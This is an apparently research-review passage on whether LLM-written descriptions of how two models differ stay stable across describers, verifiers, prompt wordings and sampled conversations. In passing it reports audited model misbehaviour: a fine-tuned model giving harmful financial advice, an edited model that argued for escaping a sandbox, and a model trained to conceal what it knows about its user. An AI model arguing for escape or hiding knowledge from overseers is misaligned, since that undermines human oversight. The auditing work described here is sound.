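Two other studies changed the describer and reported scores, but did not compare the wording of the descriptions. When Zhong and colleagues replaced their smaller GPT-3 describer with the largest version, the descriptions were more often close to human ones. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares formats for describing what kinds of text activate the internal features of GPT-2, a small language model. On 520 features, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o left the relative scores of the formats nearly unchanged. That swap changed both the describer and the evaluator, and both models come from OpenAI. The result suggests that a ranking of methods can stay the same when the describer changes, but it does not show that the descriptions do.

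### A describer of a different kind

Kempf and colleagues compared their language-model describer with a method based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable kind of text. They passed both target models' answers through a third model and looked for features that activated more often on one model's answers than on the other's. A language model then worded these features as hypotheses, but the features determined what counted as a difference.

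The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency across three pairs of target models, but their hypotheses differed in how abstract they were. Three language models rated abstractness from 1 to 5. For the two Gemini versions, the hypothesis about using tables scored 3.0 and the one about pipe and hyphen characters scored 1.33.

The difference matters more in another pair, a Qwen model before and after training on risky financial advice. The description from the language-model method was that the retrained model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". The description from the autoencoder method was that it used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful or unethical actions. A developer who read only the second description might think that just the model's grammar had changed.

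Each method also found things that the other missed. Only the language-model method reported that the retrained Qwen model wrote much shorter answers (68 tokens on average, against 496), while only the autoencoder method found its tendency toward "aggressive, high-impact, or rapid growth strategies". On the Gemini pair, the autoencoder method explicitly reported an increase in mathematical notation, which the language-model method reported only indirectly. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with equations had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. A developer using either method alone would have had a list of mostly accurate hypotheses and no sign that something large was missing.

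This comparison replaces most of the pipeline, not just the describer, so it probably overstates how much a switch from, say, Gemini to Claude would change the description. Two language models are likely to write at a more similar level of abstraction. In the third pair, neither method found the tendency the researchers had planted, which was to assume that the user is a woman. The retrained model hardly ever made this assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts, so another describer reading the same answers would not have helped.

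### Two differences that GPT-4o missed

Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck with human readers on a dataset of questions that both people and GPT-3.5 had answered. An earlier team had recruited 200 annotators to read 100 to 200 questions with both kinds of answer, and had compiled their observations into a list of differences. VibeCheck recovered most of the list but missed two items: GPT may fabricate facts, and it keeps strictly to the question, while people change the subject and pick up on hidden meanings.

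Dunlap and colleagues think GPT-4o, the describer, probably overlooked these differences because they relate to inherent weaknesses of GPT models. If so, GPT-4o should notice fabrication more readily in another company's model, and a describer from another company should notice it in GPT-3.5. They do not report testing either prediction.

Other studies show that language-model describers can report false statements by the models they describe. In Kempf and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash found factual hallucinations in the Gemma model that had learned to assume a female user. This hypothesis applied to 26.5% of held-out prompts and pointed to the right model in 72.0% of those cases. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so a describer can find this fault in a model from its own developer. However, retraining had damaged this Gemma model, which sometimes repeated itself or left answers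 incomplete. Its errors may have been easier to spot than those in GPT-3.5's fluent prose. In Pope and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5 likewise reported more incorrect statements from a Llama model that had been trained to forget Harry Potter, but GPT-5 and Llama come from different companies.

VibeCheck's design offers simpler explanations. For this dataset, GPT-4o read 40 pairs of answers per round in batches of five, and the system kept the axes that came up most often. If one GPT-3.5 answer in 20 contained a fabrication, a round would include about two fabrications, usually in no more than two of the eight batches, while a difference in length could show up in all eight. Fabrication is also harder to notice than tone, because the reader has to know the facts. And three of VibeCheck's top ten axes (longer, more thorough and more comprehensive answers) match a single item on the human list,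 so near-duplicates took up places that other differences could have filled.

The self-blindness account doesn't fit the second missed difference well, because keeping to the question is as much a virtue as a fault. GPT-4o also reported that GPT-3.5 engages less with emotions, which is hardly more flattering. The account could still hold for fabrication, but the small sample and the preference for recurring differences could have produced the same result with any describer.

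### What the describer already knows

The model writing a description also draws on its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines methods in which one language model, the verbalizer, receives a target model's internal activations and answers questions about them in plain words. In the control condition, the verbalizer receives only the text that the target model had read. On some tasks, the descriptions of activations added nothing to what the verbalizer could work out from that text. The descriptions often reflected the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than the target's.

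The finding applies only partly to a model that describes outputs, because it can see the target model's actual answers and has much less need to guess. A wrong guess should also fail when tested on held-out outputs, as all the hypotheses did when Pope and colleagues compared the Harry Potter models on prompts about personality.

A verifier can't correct a bias in what the describer looks for. Describers' training data probably includes a lot of commentary on chatbots, including complaints that they are wordy and cautious and use too many lists. If the two target models differ slightly in all these ways, a describer might report these familiar differences first and leave out an unfamiliar one. The verifier wouldn't catch the omission, because each reported claim would be true.

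The final summary in Pope and colleagues' pipeline is more likely to be influenced by GPT-5's prior expectations. No verifier tests it, and at this stage GPT-5 is told which model is the original and which is altered, and that the team is investigating side effects.

The developer could borrow the control from the activation study. She would give the describer her prompts without the answers, ask how A and B probably differ, and count how many claims from the real description also appear in this one. A claim that appears in both could still be true, but the describer could have written it without reading the answers.

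The describer's similarity to the target model may matter too. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several explainer models to describe what kinds of text activate the internal features of a single target, Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of the target generally did better than other models, even more capable ones, and explainers more similar to the target also tended to do better. Similarity helped on this task, whereas Dunlap and colleagues suspected that it had hurt.

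Most of this advantage probably doesn't extend to describers that read the target's outputs as ordinary text. Li and colleagues feed the target's activation directly into the explainer, and a copy of the target is already suited to that format.

In another of their tasks, which is closer to describing behavior, the explainer predicts whether removing a hint would change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and what the new answer would be. Qwen explained both models better than Llama did, so general ability mattered. But each model also explained itself better than it explained the other. These explainers were trained for the task, while the main pipelines use off-the-shelf describers, so the result may not carry over to them, but it is a reason to test describers from more than one family.

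### Replacing the verifier

Yang and colleagues studied verifier swaps more directly. They gave a "guesser" model the summaries of two models and both models' answers to a short quiz, and asked it to match them up. Random guessing would score 0.5. On four school and college subjects, the scores were 0.70 to 0.84 with Llama-3.1-405B as the guesser, 0.63 to 0.73 with Llama-3-70B, and 0.43 to 0.49 with Llama-3-8B, so a test with only the smallest guesser would have made the summaries look useless.

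Pope and colleagues reran their whole pipeline on all three of their altered models with two other verifiers, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5-nano, and kept GPT-5 as the describer. The altered models are a Llama model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning distillation), the one with ten edited facts (knowledge editing), and the one trained to forget Harry Potter (unlearning). The table gives the average number of hypotheses validated per prompt bank, with the average AUC of all hypotheses in brackets.

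| Change to the model | Qwen3-Next | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 52.7 (0.675) | 53.3 (0.677) | 44.7 (0.636) |
| Knowledge editing | 29.3 (0.627) | 14.0 (0.567) | 16.7 (0.585) |
| Unlearning | 3.3 (0.502) | 0.3 (0.480) | 0.7 (0.490) |

All three verifiers rank the changes in the same order, with distillation having the largest effect and unlearning the smallest. Pope and colleagues conclude that their broad findings do not depend on the choice of verifier. But for knowledge editing, using Gemini as the verifier yields about half as many validated hypotheses as using Qwen.

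Some of this gap could be chance, because these were full reruns and GPT-5 wrote new hypotheses each time. Over the three prompt banks, the totals for knowledge editing are 88 with Qwen as the verifier, 42 with Gemini and 50 with GPT-5-nano. In the main experiment, where Qwen was the verifier, the count for the personality prompts had a standard deviation of 12 between runs, and the counts for the other two banks varied much less. Drops of 46 and 38 are larger than this variation would usually produce.

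The threshold for validation explains why the middle row changes most. In the main experiment, the weakest knowledge-editing hypotheses to pass had AUCs of about 0.58 to 0.60. The average hypothesis was above this range with Qwen, about level with it with GPT-5-nano, and below it with Gemini, so a modest loss of sensitivity made many hypotheses fail. Most of the distillation hypotheses were far enough above the threshold to still pass. On the personality prompts, Gemini as verifier passed 117 of 135 hypotheses about the distilled model, compared with an average of 108 for Qwen. It passed only 9 of 135 about the edited model, compared with an average of 41 for Qwen.

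The hypotheses near the threshold can be the ones a developer most needs. The main experiment found that the edited model had started using clinical language and diagnostic scales on prompts about neuroticism (AUC 0.729). It also found that, on prompts about escaping a sandbox, the edited model more often treated confinement as imprisonment and argued for escape (AUC 0.584). A slightly less sensitive verifier would probably keep the hypothesis about clinical language and drop the one about escape. A hypothesis that fails with one verifier may therefore still be true, especially if the verifier is a small, cheap model.

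Pope and colleagues also had pairs of verifiers score identical hypotheses, which removes variation due to the describer. For distillation and knowledge editing, the rank correlation between the two verifiers' AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.91, so they broadly agreed on which hypotheses were stronger. For unlearning, where there was little to detect, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.56.

They then compared the top fifth of hypotheses under each verifier, dividing the number of hypotheses on both lists by the number on either. The result ranged from 0.18 to 0.67. One prompt bank has 50 hypotheses, so its top fifth contains ten. For that bank, 0.67 means the two lists share eight hypotheses, and 0.18 means they share three. Two random lists of ten would share two on average.

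The published table of these overlap figures may contain a copying error. In seven of the nine settings, the overlap between Qwen and Gemini is identical to the overlap between Qwen and GPT-5-nano. This could easily happen by chance in the smallest prompt bank, where the top fifth is only three hypotheses, but it is surprising in the largest, where the top fifth is 27. The correlations do differ between the two verifiers, and they also indicate that a new verifier would change the order of the list, especially when the target models differ only slightly.

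## Does the description change with the instructions given to the describer?

The developer can also keep the models the same and change her request. If she replaces "How do A and B differ?" with "What differences are there between A and B?", she is still asking the same thing, so a different description would be a sign of instability. If she asks for differences in content and not style, she has changed the question and should hope for a different answer. Zhong and colleagues also changed the question when they added the user's goal to the prompt, and the hypotheses became more relevant.

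Some edits to the instructions seem to affect only formatting but also change the task. A word limit, a maximum number of findings or a rule of one trait per sentence affects which differences the describer has room to report.

### Two published prompts

Dunlap and colleagues ask GPT-4o for axes, each with a short description of its low and high ends. The two ends must be mutually exclusive, so that a person could "easily and reliably" place any pair of answers on the axis. A second prompt, used to shorten the list, gives "complexity" as an example of a good axis. Its examples of bad axes are "content quality", because it isn't clear what high quality means, and "language and communication", because it combines several concepts.

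This format suits traits that every answer has to some degree, such as formality or length, better than odd habits that appear only in certain places. In Pope and colleagues' study, the model with ten edited facts often recast entertainers as political figures with ties to Albania or the USSR. That habit is hard to express as a scale on which any two answers can be placed. GPT-4o also missed fabricated facts in the comparison with human readers, and the demand for easy judgments may have been part of the reason. However, VibeCheck did produce an axis for technical accuracy on other data.

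Pope and colleagues' prompt tells the describer to prioritize content over style and asks for differences "grounded in the specific details" of the texts. The answer can be up to 100 words long and combine several traits, and it doesn't need a scale. For example, one hypothesis about the distilled model covers narrative asides, contradictory claims, step-by-step reasoning, ethical limits and transparency. VibeCheck's rules would require a separate axis for each.

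The format can change the measured stability even when the describer notices the same things. Suppose two runs each find four traits and have three in common. If each trait is written as a separate statement, theme churn is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. If each run puts all its traits in one long statement, the two statements would probably match, and churn would be 0.

Neither prompt offers "no clear difference" as an answer. Both start from the premise that the models differ, so a describer that follows its instructions will always report a difference.

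A model can also produce a plausible description from the request alone, without any data. As a baseline for VibeCheck, Dunlap and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten common ways in which language models differ, using nearly the same words as their main prompt but giving it no answers to read. Five items on its list (formality, emotional tone, humor, engagement and assertiveness) loosely match five of the ten axes that VibeCheck found when it compared Llama 3 with other models. The other five axes, which include bold type, personal pronouns and comments on ethics, have no close counterpart on the list. Predictions of which model wrote an answer were 80% accurate with the axes found from data and 72% accurate with GPT-4o's list.

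### What a shorter limit might lose

Pope and colleagues condensed some of GPT-5's hypotheses by hand for their tables and had the verifier score the short versions too. The AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.746 for a hypothesis about how the distilled model handles prompts on narcissism, and rose from 0.730 to 0.789 for one about human monitoring of AI.

For the edited model, the AUC of the hypothesis about escaping a sandbox dropped from 0.584 to 0.562, and that of one about maximizing its impact on the world dropped from 0.595 to 0.562. The weakest hypotheses to pass on these prompts had AUCs of about 0.58, so the short versions would probably have failed. With 200 scores per hypothesis, chance can move an AUC by about 0.04, which could explain both drops. Chance is a less likely explanation for the much larger drop on narcissism. A developer who cuts the word limit from 100 to 30 may therefore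 miss some findings.

### Telling the describer to look elsewhere

In Pope and colleagues' pipeline, the optional request to look for something new also changes the describer prompt during a run. The request first appears once there are ten hypotheses, and its wording depends on what the run has found so far, so two runs with identical settings can give the describer different instructions.

The team tested the effect of this diversification instruction by removing it. They used the 135 topics of the personality prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the verifier, and showed the describer 10, 20 or 30 outputs from each model.

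| Change to the model | Outputs shown | Validated, instruction on | Validated, instruction off | AUC, on | AUC, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 10 | 114 | 128 | 0.706 | 0.755 |
| Reasoning distillation | 20 | 117 | 124 | 0.702 | 0.755 |
| Reasoning distillation | 30 | 111 | 125 | 0.712 | 0.756 |
| Knowledge editing | 10 | 19 | 25 | 0.536 | 0.540 |
| Knowledge editing | 20 | 9 | 18 | 0.521 | 0.538 |
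| Knowledge editing | 30 | 16 | 29 | 0.526 | 0.536 |

In all six comparisons, more hypotheses passed and the average AUC was higher without the instruction. This consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance, but the size of the effect is uncertain, especially for knowledge editing. With the instruction, the number of passing hypotheses for the edited model went from 19 to 9 to 16 as the sample grew, so the doubling from 9 to 18 without it in the 20-output row could be largely noise.

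The hypotheses became slightly less varied without the instruction. With 20 outputs, the diversity score fell from 0.898 to 0.874 for distillation and from 0.907 to 0.899 for knowledge editing. This score only measures how few words the hypotheses share, so hypotheses that state the same finding in different words still count as varied.

Pope and colleagues' explanation is that, without the instruction, the describer more often rediscovers the differences that are easiest to detect. If so, removing the instruction would probably make repeated descriptions more alike, since the obvious differences would come up every time, but the descriptions would also cover less. The researchers kept the instruction because they preferred broader coverage for an audit, but they did not test whether it makes findings less likely to recur across runs.

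### A prompt written for consistency

Bagal and colleagues tried to make the results more stable by changing the prompt. They wrote three prompts for Claude Opus 4.8 to analyze 1,000 customer-support records. The minimal prompt contained only the task and the output format. The bottom-up prompt told Claude to extract points from each record, then merge those with similar meanings. The consistency-first prompt called for standard labels, stable boundaries between themes, no overlap and a fixed way of breaking ties. The team ran each prompt ten times per question in two setups, with Claude reading the records either all at once or in batches.

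The consistency-first prompt had the lowest churn of the prompts, but it still averaged 0.803 over the two setups. An agent that also ran on Opus but looked up themes in a fixed taxonomy had a churn of 0.104, so supplying labels produced much more stable descriptions than asking for stable labels.

The paper does not report churn for the other two prompts, so it is unclear how much the consistency instructions helped. Bagal and colleagues had disqualified both prompts because too few answers in the batch setup had the required format. The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of wording, because churn is measured between runs that used the same prompt and the three prompts prescribe different procedures. Each prompt could produce the same themes on every run and still produce different themes from the other two.

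### Paraphrases as raters

No published study appears to have reworded a describer's prompt without changing its meaning and compared the resulting descriptions. Researchers have done this for labeling, where a model sorts each text into one of several given categories.

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, borrow a method from studies with human coders, in which several people label the same texts and the researcher measures how well they agree. Here, the coders are different wordings of one prompt. A separate model paraphrases the original prompt, and the labeling model applies each of ten versions to the same texts, up to 500 of them. The stability score is Krippendorff's alpha:

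α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Barrie and colleagues treat 0.8 as a rough benchmark for strong agreement. They also run the original prompt 30 times and score those runs separately to measure how much the labels vary without any rewording.

The paraphrasing model's temperature controls how far the new versions differ from the original instructions. Close paraphrases are the main test, because a researcher might have written any of them. The team uses distant paraphrases only as a stress test, because they can become garbled or change the meaning.

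In the main experiments, GPT-3.5 performed twelve labeling tasks. Most were stable when the prompt stayed the same, but the stability of several fell below 0.8 or fluctuated widely even when the prompt was paraphrased fairly closely. These included judging the tone of news articles and the stance of political tweets.

Some of this instability came from formatting errors rather than the model's judgment. When the model sorted survey answers by the political issue they named, many of its replies were not in the required format, and agreement rose sharply after Barrie and colleagues removed those replies. Removing misformatted replies made little difference when the model predicted people's votes from profiles that left out party and ideology, which points to a problem with the task itself.

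### Sixty-four prompts

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether changing the prompt affects labels most for texts that people also find hard to label. They took yes-or-no labeling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each, and built 64 prompts by switching six components on or off: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, classification rules, label wording, background on the study and a cue to reason step by step. The prompts differ in content as well as wording, since a prompt without the rules leaves more for the model to decide.

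Seven open-weight models labeled every text with all 64 prompts. If p is the share of prompts that lead to "yes", the disagreement on a text is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all prompts give the same label and 0.5 when they split evenly. For six of the seven models, average disagreement was higher on texts that had divided three human coders. In the tasks where people agreed more overall, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 0.053 to 0.161, roughly the difference between two and six prompts out of 64 giving the minority label. Mistral 7B was the exception, with 0.186 on texts the coders agreed on and 0.173 on texts that divided them.

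When Nakamura and colleagues ran one prompt ten times, Qwen2.5-7B changed its label on only about 2% of texts, whether or not the coders had disagreed about them, so random variation explains little of its rise. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label on 11% of the clear texts and 41% of those the coders had disagreed about, so much of its disagreement between prompts could be ordinary variation between runs.

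Clearer instructions helped in one task, about an adversary's domestic politics. With more explicit definitions and rules, agreement among the human coders rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the more capable models also agreed more with the coders. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions.

Describer prompts can be just as unclear. Pope and colleagues ask for content over style without saying how to tell them apart. Their describer reported that the edited model adopts a clinical voice and uses rating scales, which they call a stylistic shift. Including examples of what counts as content, like VibeCheck's examples of good and bad axes, might make the instruction easier to apply consistently.

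### A test for open-ended descriptions

In labeling, every text gets a label from each prompt, so disagreements between prompts are easy to find, but two descriptions may have no statements in common. Adapting the test to describers would therefore require matching statements by meaning, checking that they point to the same model, and using theme churn instead of alpha.

A test of the prompt's wording would also need repeat runs for every version. Suppose the developer writes five versions of her prompt and runs each five times on the same saved answers. This gives 50 pairs of descriptions with the same wording and 250 pairs with different wordings. If average churn is 0.60 for the same-wording pairs and 0.63 for the different-wording pairs, rewording has added only 0.03.

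A test of prompt wording has to keep the describer, word limit, number of findings and output format the same, with any diversification instruction turned off. A person should read the paraphrases, because "the main differences" and "the most surprising differences" look similar but are different questions. The test should count answers in the wrong format separately. If the labeling results carry over, wording will matter most when the two target models are nearly alike, so the test should include such a pair.

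The developer should also include one prompt that changes the question, such as one that asks about style instead of content. If this prompt changes the description no more than a paraphrase does, the describer may be ignoring that part of its instructions, and agreement between paraphrases would then be weak evidence of stability.

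## Does the description change with the conversations sampled?

The developer can keep the models and the describer prompt fixed and change only the conversations. She can draw another few hundred questions from the same log of user chats, or switch to a different prompt bank, such as exam problems. If she draws again from the same log, she is still measuring how A and B differ on user chats, so the description should stay the same, apart from the variation that Bagal and colleagues found even between runs on identical records. If she switches banks, the description may correctly change, because A and B may differ in other ways in the new setting.

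*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) compares the effect of changing the prompts within a style with the effect of changing the style, though it measures the topics that models write about, not differences between models. The study split its prompts into two sets with no overlap, and the two sets led to nearly the same mix of topics within each of six styles. The mix changed between styles. Math and programming ranked near the top when the prompts were conversational phrases or bare punctuation, while expository prompts led to more medicine and biology. The mix of topics over a whole set of outputs is probably much steadier than a short list of differences between models, which a describer may write after reading only 20 answers.

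### What a small sample leaves out

A describer can report a behavior only if it appears in the outputs it reads. Suppose a behavior appears in a share f of cases, and the describer reads k cases drawn at random. Each case lacks the behavior with probability 1 − f, so all k of them lack it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, and

chance of at least one appearance = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

The most alarming hypothesis in the study by Kempf and colleagues was that the Qwen model retrained on risky financial advice gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The hypothesis applied in only 17 of 500 held-out cases (3.4%), and it was right in all 17. A random sample of 20 cases would miss a behavior this rare about half the time, and a sample of 100 would miss it about 3% of the time. The table gives the chance that a sample contains no such case.

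| Frequency of the behavior | 20 cases | 60 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 3.4% | 50% | 13% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 17.2% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

These sample sizes are realistic. Pope and colleagues show their describer 20 outputs per model for each topic, VibeCheck's describer reads at most 60 pairs by default, and Kempf and colleagues' describer reads 1,000. (The formula fits only VibeCheck's first round, because later rounds use pairs that the system got wrong.) With two separate samples of 20, harmful advice has a 50% chance of appearing in only one. The two descriptions could then differ even if each covered everything in its sample.

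The 3.4% figure rests on only 17 cases, so the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 5%. The chance of missing the behavior in 20 outputs would then range from about two thirds to one third. Frequency also depends on how broadly the hypothesis is worded. The autoencoder method in the same study described much the same behavior more broadly, as counterintuitive or potentially harmful advice, often presented as a simplified or overly confident solution. That description had an accuracy of 96.5% and applied in 17.2% of cases, so a sample of 20 outputs would rarely lack an example.

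A describer looking for general differences may still not report a behavior that appears once, because it could treat a single case as an oddity. If it reports harmful advice only after seeing it twice, the chance of a report is 15% with 20 outputs and 86% with 100. Kempf and colleagues' describer comments on each pair separately, so it can remark on a single case, but the remark reaches the final description only if enough similar remarks form a cluster.

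The formula also treats all prompts alike. A frequency of 3.4% could mean that a few prompts trigger the behavior nearly every time, or that every prompt triggers it occasionally. The developer needs new prompts in the first case, but in the second she can sample more answers to the prompts she already has. One participant in *Beyond One Output* sampled repeatedly in this way before she had programmatic access to a model. She had her husband and a graduate student run prompts by hand hundreds of times in ChatGPT to look for rare behaviors.

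Grouping the prompts by topic can help detect the first kind of behavior. Suppose all the harmful advice came from a topic that makes up 5% of the prompt bank. Then 68% of the outputs on that topic would contain harmful advice, and a sample of 20 would almost certainly include some. Pope and colleagues' method has this advantage whenever a behavior happens to be concentrated in one of its topics.

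No practical sample will include the rarest behaviors. A description based on 1,000 conversations could stay the same across new samples and still omit a behavior that occurs once in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model may give only safe responses in a small test and still reveal dangerous information once it has processed billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each query produces a given behavior, and use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the behavior across up to a thousand times as many queries. The method needs a target behavior, but a describer is supposed to find behaviors nobody has named.

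### Repeated draws from one bank

Pope and colleagues' experiment with planted traits comes closest to testing descriptions on fresh samples, because each of the four runs per trait used new prompts, hypotheses and held-out outputs. Every run recovered its trait, on average in about two thirds of the unrelated topics.

In one example, the planted trait was Hinduism and the prompt was a question about whether the model would say that same-gender attraction is natural. The unmodified Gemini model cited scientific understanding and said it has no personal opinions. The version with the trait discussed the Vedas and dharma. GPT-5's hypothesis contrasted a neutral AI with one that answers "through a Hindu-dharma lens".

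The team attributed 81.5% of the variance in these results to which trait they had planted, 0.7% to differences between runs, and 17.7% to everything else. The 0.7% makes the method look more repeatable than it is. It measures only whether some runs did better than others across all the traits, and there was little reason to expect that. If Hinduism appeared in 80% of the topics in one run and 90% in the next, while another trait appeared less often, both changes would count toward the 17.7%.

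The published recovery rates give a rough estimate of how large such changes were. If the breakdown refers to the share of topics that revealed each trait, that share typically varied by about nine percentage points between runs, or three of the 35 topics. Chance alone would produce nearly as much variation if the topics were independent. The estimate covers only how many topics revealed a trait, so which topics did could also have changed between runs.

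The experiment can't isolate the effect of the sample because the prompts, hypotheses and tests all changed together. Isolating it would take several runs on each of several samples, as with prompt wordings.

Planted traits are also an easy case. The hypotheses in this experiment had an average AUC of 0.94, while the validated hypotheses about the model with ten edited facts averaged 0.63 on the full set of personality prompts. A model playing a devout Hindu will mention its religion in most answers, so ten outputs are enough. But opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10% of the topics, probably because Gemini was reluctant to express it. Atheism (48%) and support for gun rights (46%) tended to appear only when the prompt touched on related issues.

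Some topics were much better than others at revealing unrelated traits. Prompts about wanting a large following revealed 95% of the planted traits, while prompts about conservative politics revealed 41%. Prompts about opposing LGBTQ rights revealed 87%, although that trait was the hardest to detect when planted. A developer would have trouble guessing which topics will reveal the most, which is a reason to use a wide range.

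Showing the describer 20 or 30 outputs per model instead of 10 had no consistent effect on the average AUC or the number of validated hypotheses in Pope and colleagues' tests of the diversification instruction.

This result is consistent with the sampling formula, under which going from 10 outputs to 30 raises the chance of including a behavior that appears in 3.4% of outputs from 29% to 65%. The describer writes one hypothesis per topic however many outputs it reads, and that hypothesis would usually describe a common difference. The test measured how many topics yielded a valid hypothesis, and ten outputs are often enough to produce one. It did not measure whether larger samples bring out rarer behaviors or make the same claims more likely to recur.

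### The same models on different prompt banks

Pope and colleagues used three prompt banks that differ in format as well as subject. The personality bank, called Persona, presents statements and asks whether the model would say them. BOLD gives the first six to nine words of a Wikipedia sentence for the model to finish. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with a common misconception. The table shows the average number of hypotheses validated over three runs, with the share of topics in brackets. (The paper's prose swaps BOLD and TruthfulQA at one point, so these figures follow its table.)

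| Change to the model | Persona (135 topics) | BOLD (50 topics) | TruthfulQA (15 topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (80%) | 25.3 (51%) | 12.7 (85%) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (30%) | 37.3 (75%) | 12.7 (85%) |
| Unlearning | 0 (0%) | 10 (20%) | 0.67 (4%) |

The model trained to forget Harry Potter looks unchanged on Persona, but side effects appear on BOLD. When asked to complete sentences about actors or churches, it more often left blanks, gave vague filler or got facts wrong. None of the hypotheses on BOLD mention Harry Potter. The side effects were mild (the highest AUC was 0.644), but a developer who tested the model only on Persona would have concluded that there were none.

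The bank can affect which change looks larger. Distillation has far more validated hypotheses than knowledge editing on Persona, but fewer on BOLD. Part of this reversal may come from the test, because the team collected 200 scores per hypothesis for knowledge editing and only 120 for distillation, which made weaker differences easier to validate for knowledge editing. On BOLD, the validated hypotheses for the two changes had nearly the same average AUC, so it is safer to conclude only that distillation's clear lead on Persona does not carry over to BOLD.

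The content of the description changes too. GPT-5's summary of the edited model lists the topics that support each theme, which makes it possible to count them by bank:

| Theme for the edited model | Persona | BOLD | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns prompts into quizzes or rating scales | 32 of 135 | 8 of 50 | 0 of 15 |
| Drifts into politics about Albania, Belarus or the USSR | 4 of 135 | 15 of 50 | 11 of 15 |

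With Persona alone, the quizzes would probably have been the main finding, and the political drift might have looked like a minor oddity. TruthfulQA alone would have shown mostly the drift and no quizzes. GPT-5's summary describes the drift as happening "regardless of topic", which these counts contradict. The counts are approximate because no verifier checked which hypotheses support which theme. GPT-5 was also told to look for new differences, so it may not have reported a theme every time it appeared.

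Pope and colleagues also measure how well a hypothesis works on other topics in the same bank (its cross-context AUC). One distillation hypothesis, about step-by-step reasoning and explicit ethical limits, scored 0.919 on its own topic and 0.952 on others, so it describes a general habit. The hypothesis that the edited model recasts entertainers as political figures scored 0.877 on its own topic but only 0.555 on others. The one about escaping a sandbox fell from 0.584 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing. All three passed the test on their own topics, but the last two don't describe general traits of the model.

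### A habit that the prompts rarely trigger

In the study by Kempf and colleagues, neither method found that the retrained Gemma model assumes its user is a woman. The model comes from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which trained it to answer as if it knew the user's gender but never reveal that it does. The training had worked, since the model does show this assumption on suitable prompts, such as "What should I wear to a wedding?"

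Kempf and colleagues investigated why the habit didn't show in their WildChat sample. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 prompts was to bring out an assumption about gender, and only 57 scored at least 4 out of 5. For these prompts, they generated 200 answers each from the retrained model and the original. Both models assumed a female user in less than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. A follow-up with 513 of the most suitable prompts, selected from nearly 20,000, gave the same result.

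A larger sample from WildChat would therefore not have helped. At a rate below 7%, one answer to each of the 57 prompts would give at most about four assumptions in total, and the original model would make about as many. The models hardly differed in this respect on WildChat, so it was correct to leave the habit out of a description based on WildChat. The description would mislead only readers who thought it also covered questions about wedding clothes.

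The retrained model's answers to a single prompt also varied. When asked for a travel article on staying safe in Morocco, it assumed a female reader in 30% of its answers. The pipeline collects one answer per prompt, so it would miss this behavior on this prompt 70% of the time. The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also judged assumptions inconsistently. It marked one packing guide as assuming a female reader and another as neutral, although both contained the phrase "especially for women" in nearly identical sentences.

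Short conversations can also hide behaviors. Pope and colleagues cut each answer off at 112 tokens, or roughly 80 words, to save memory and money. A model that tends to end its long answers with a warning would rarely reach the warning. Each conversation also had only one prompt and one answer, so a habit that develops over many turns, such as gradually giving in to a persistent user, could not appear.

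### Unstable descriptions and models that vary

The choice of prompts can reverse a description even when the models behave consistently. Suppose model A gives a longer answer than model B to 80% of coding questions but only 30% of personal ones. If 70% of the prompts are coding questions and the rest are personal, A's answer is longer in 65% of cases (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3). If only 30% are coding questions, A's answer is longer in 45%. A describer would conclude from the first set that A gives longer answers, and from the second that B does. Both conclusions are correct for the prompts used, and they no longer seem to conflict if the descriptions mention the type of question.

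The developer can investigate a change like this by having the verifier score the old hypotheses on the new bank. Suppose "A is funnier" appears in a description based on creative writing but not in one based on science questions. If the verifier finds that A is also funnier on the science questions, the second description omitted a real difference, which is instability. If the claim fails on the science questions but holds on fresh creative writing prompts, A's humor depends on the setting and the descriptions can both be right. If it fails on the fresh writing prompts too, the original finding was probably a fluke.

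Dunlap and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with Llama 3 and its rivals. They had GPT-4o-mini sort the prompts into STEM questions (including coding), writing or chat, and neither, then ran VibeCheck separately on the first two groups. For STEM, only seven axes passed the threshold for separability. Three concerned an enthusiastic or engaging tone, and the others included jargon and error handling in code. For writing and chat, ten passed, including humor, empathy, imaginative storytelling and clear structure with headings or lists.

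These lists come from one run each, so some of the contrast may be chance. But Dunlap and colleagues also scored both groups on the same list of ten common differences, written by GPT-4o, so the describer could not have caused a change in those scores. Predictions of which model wrote an answer were 66% accurate for STEM and 75% for writing. Humor and emotional tone separated the models less on STEM than on writing, while logical rigor separated them more.

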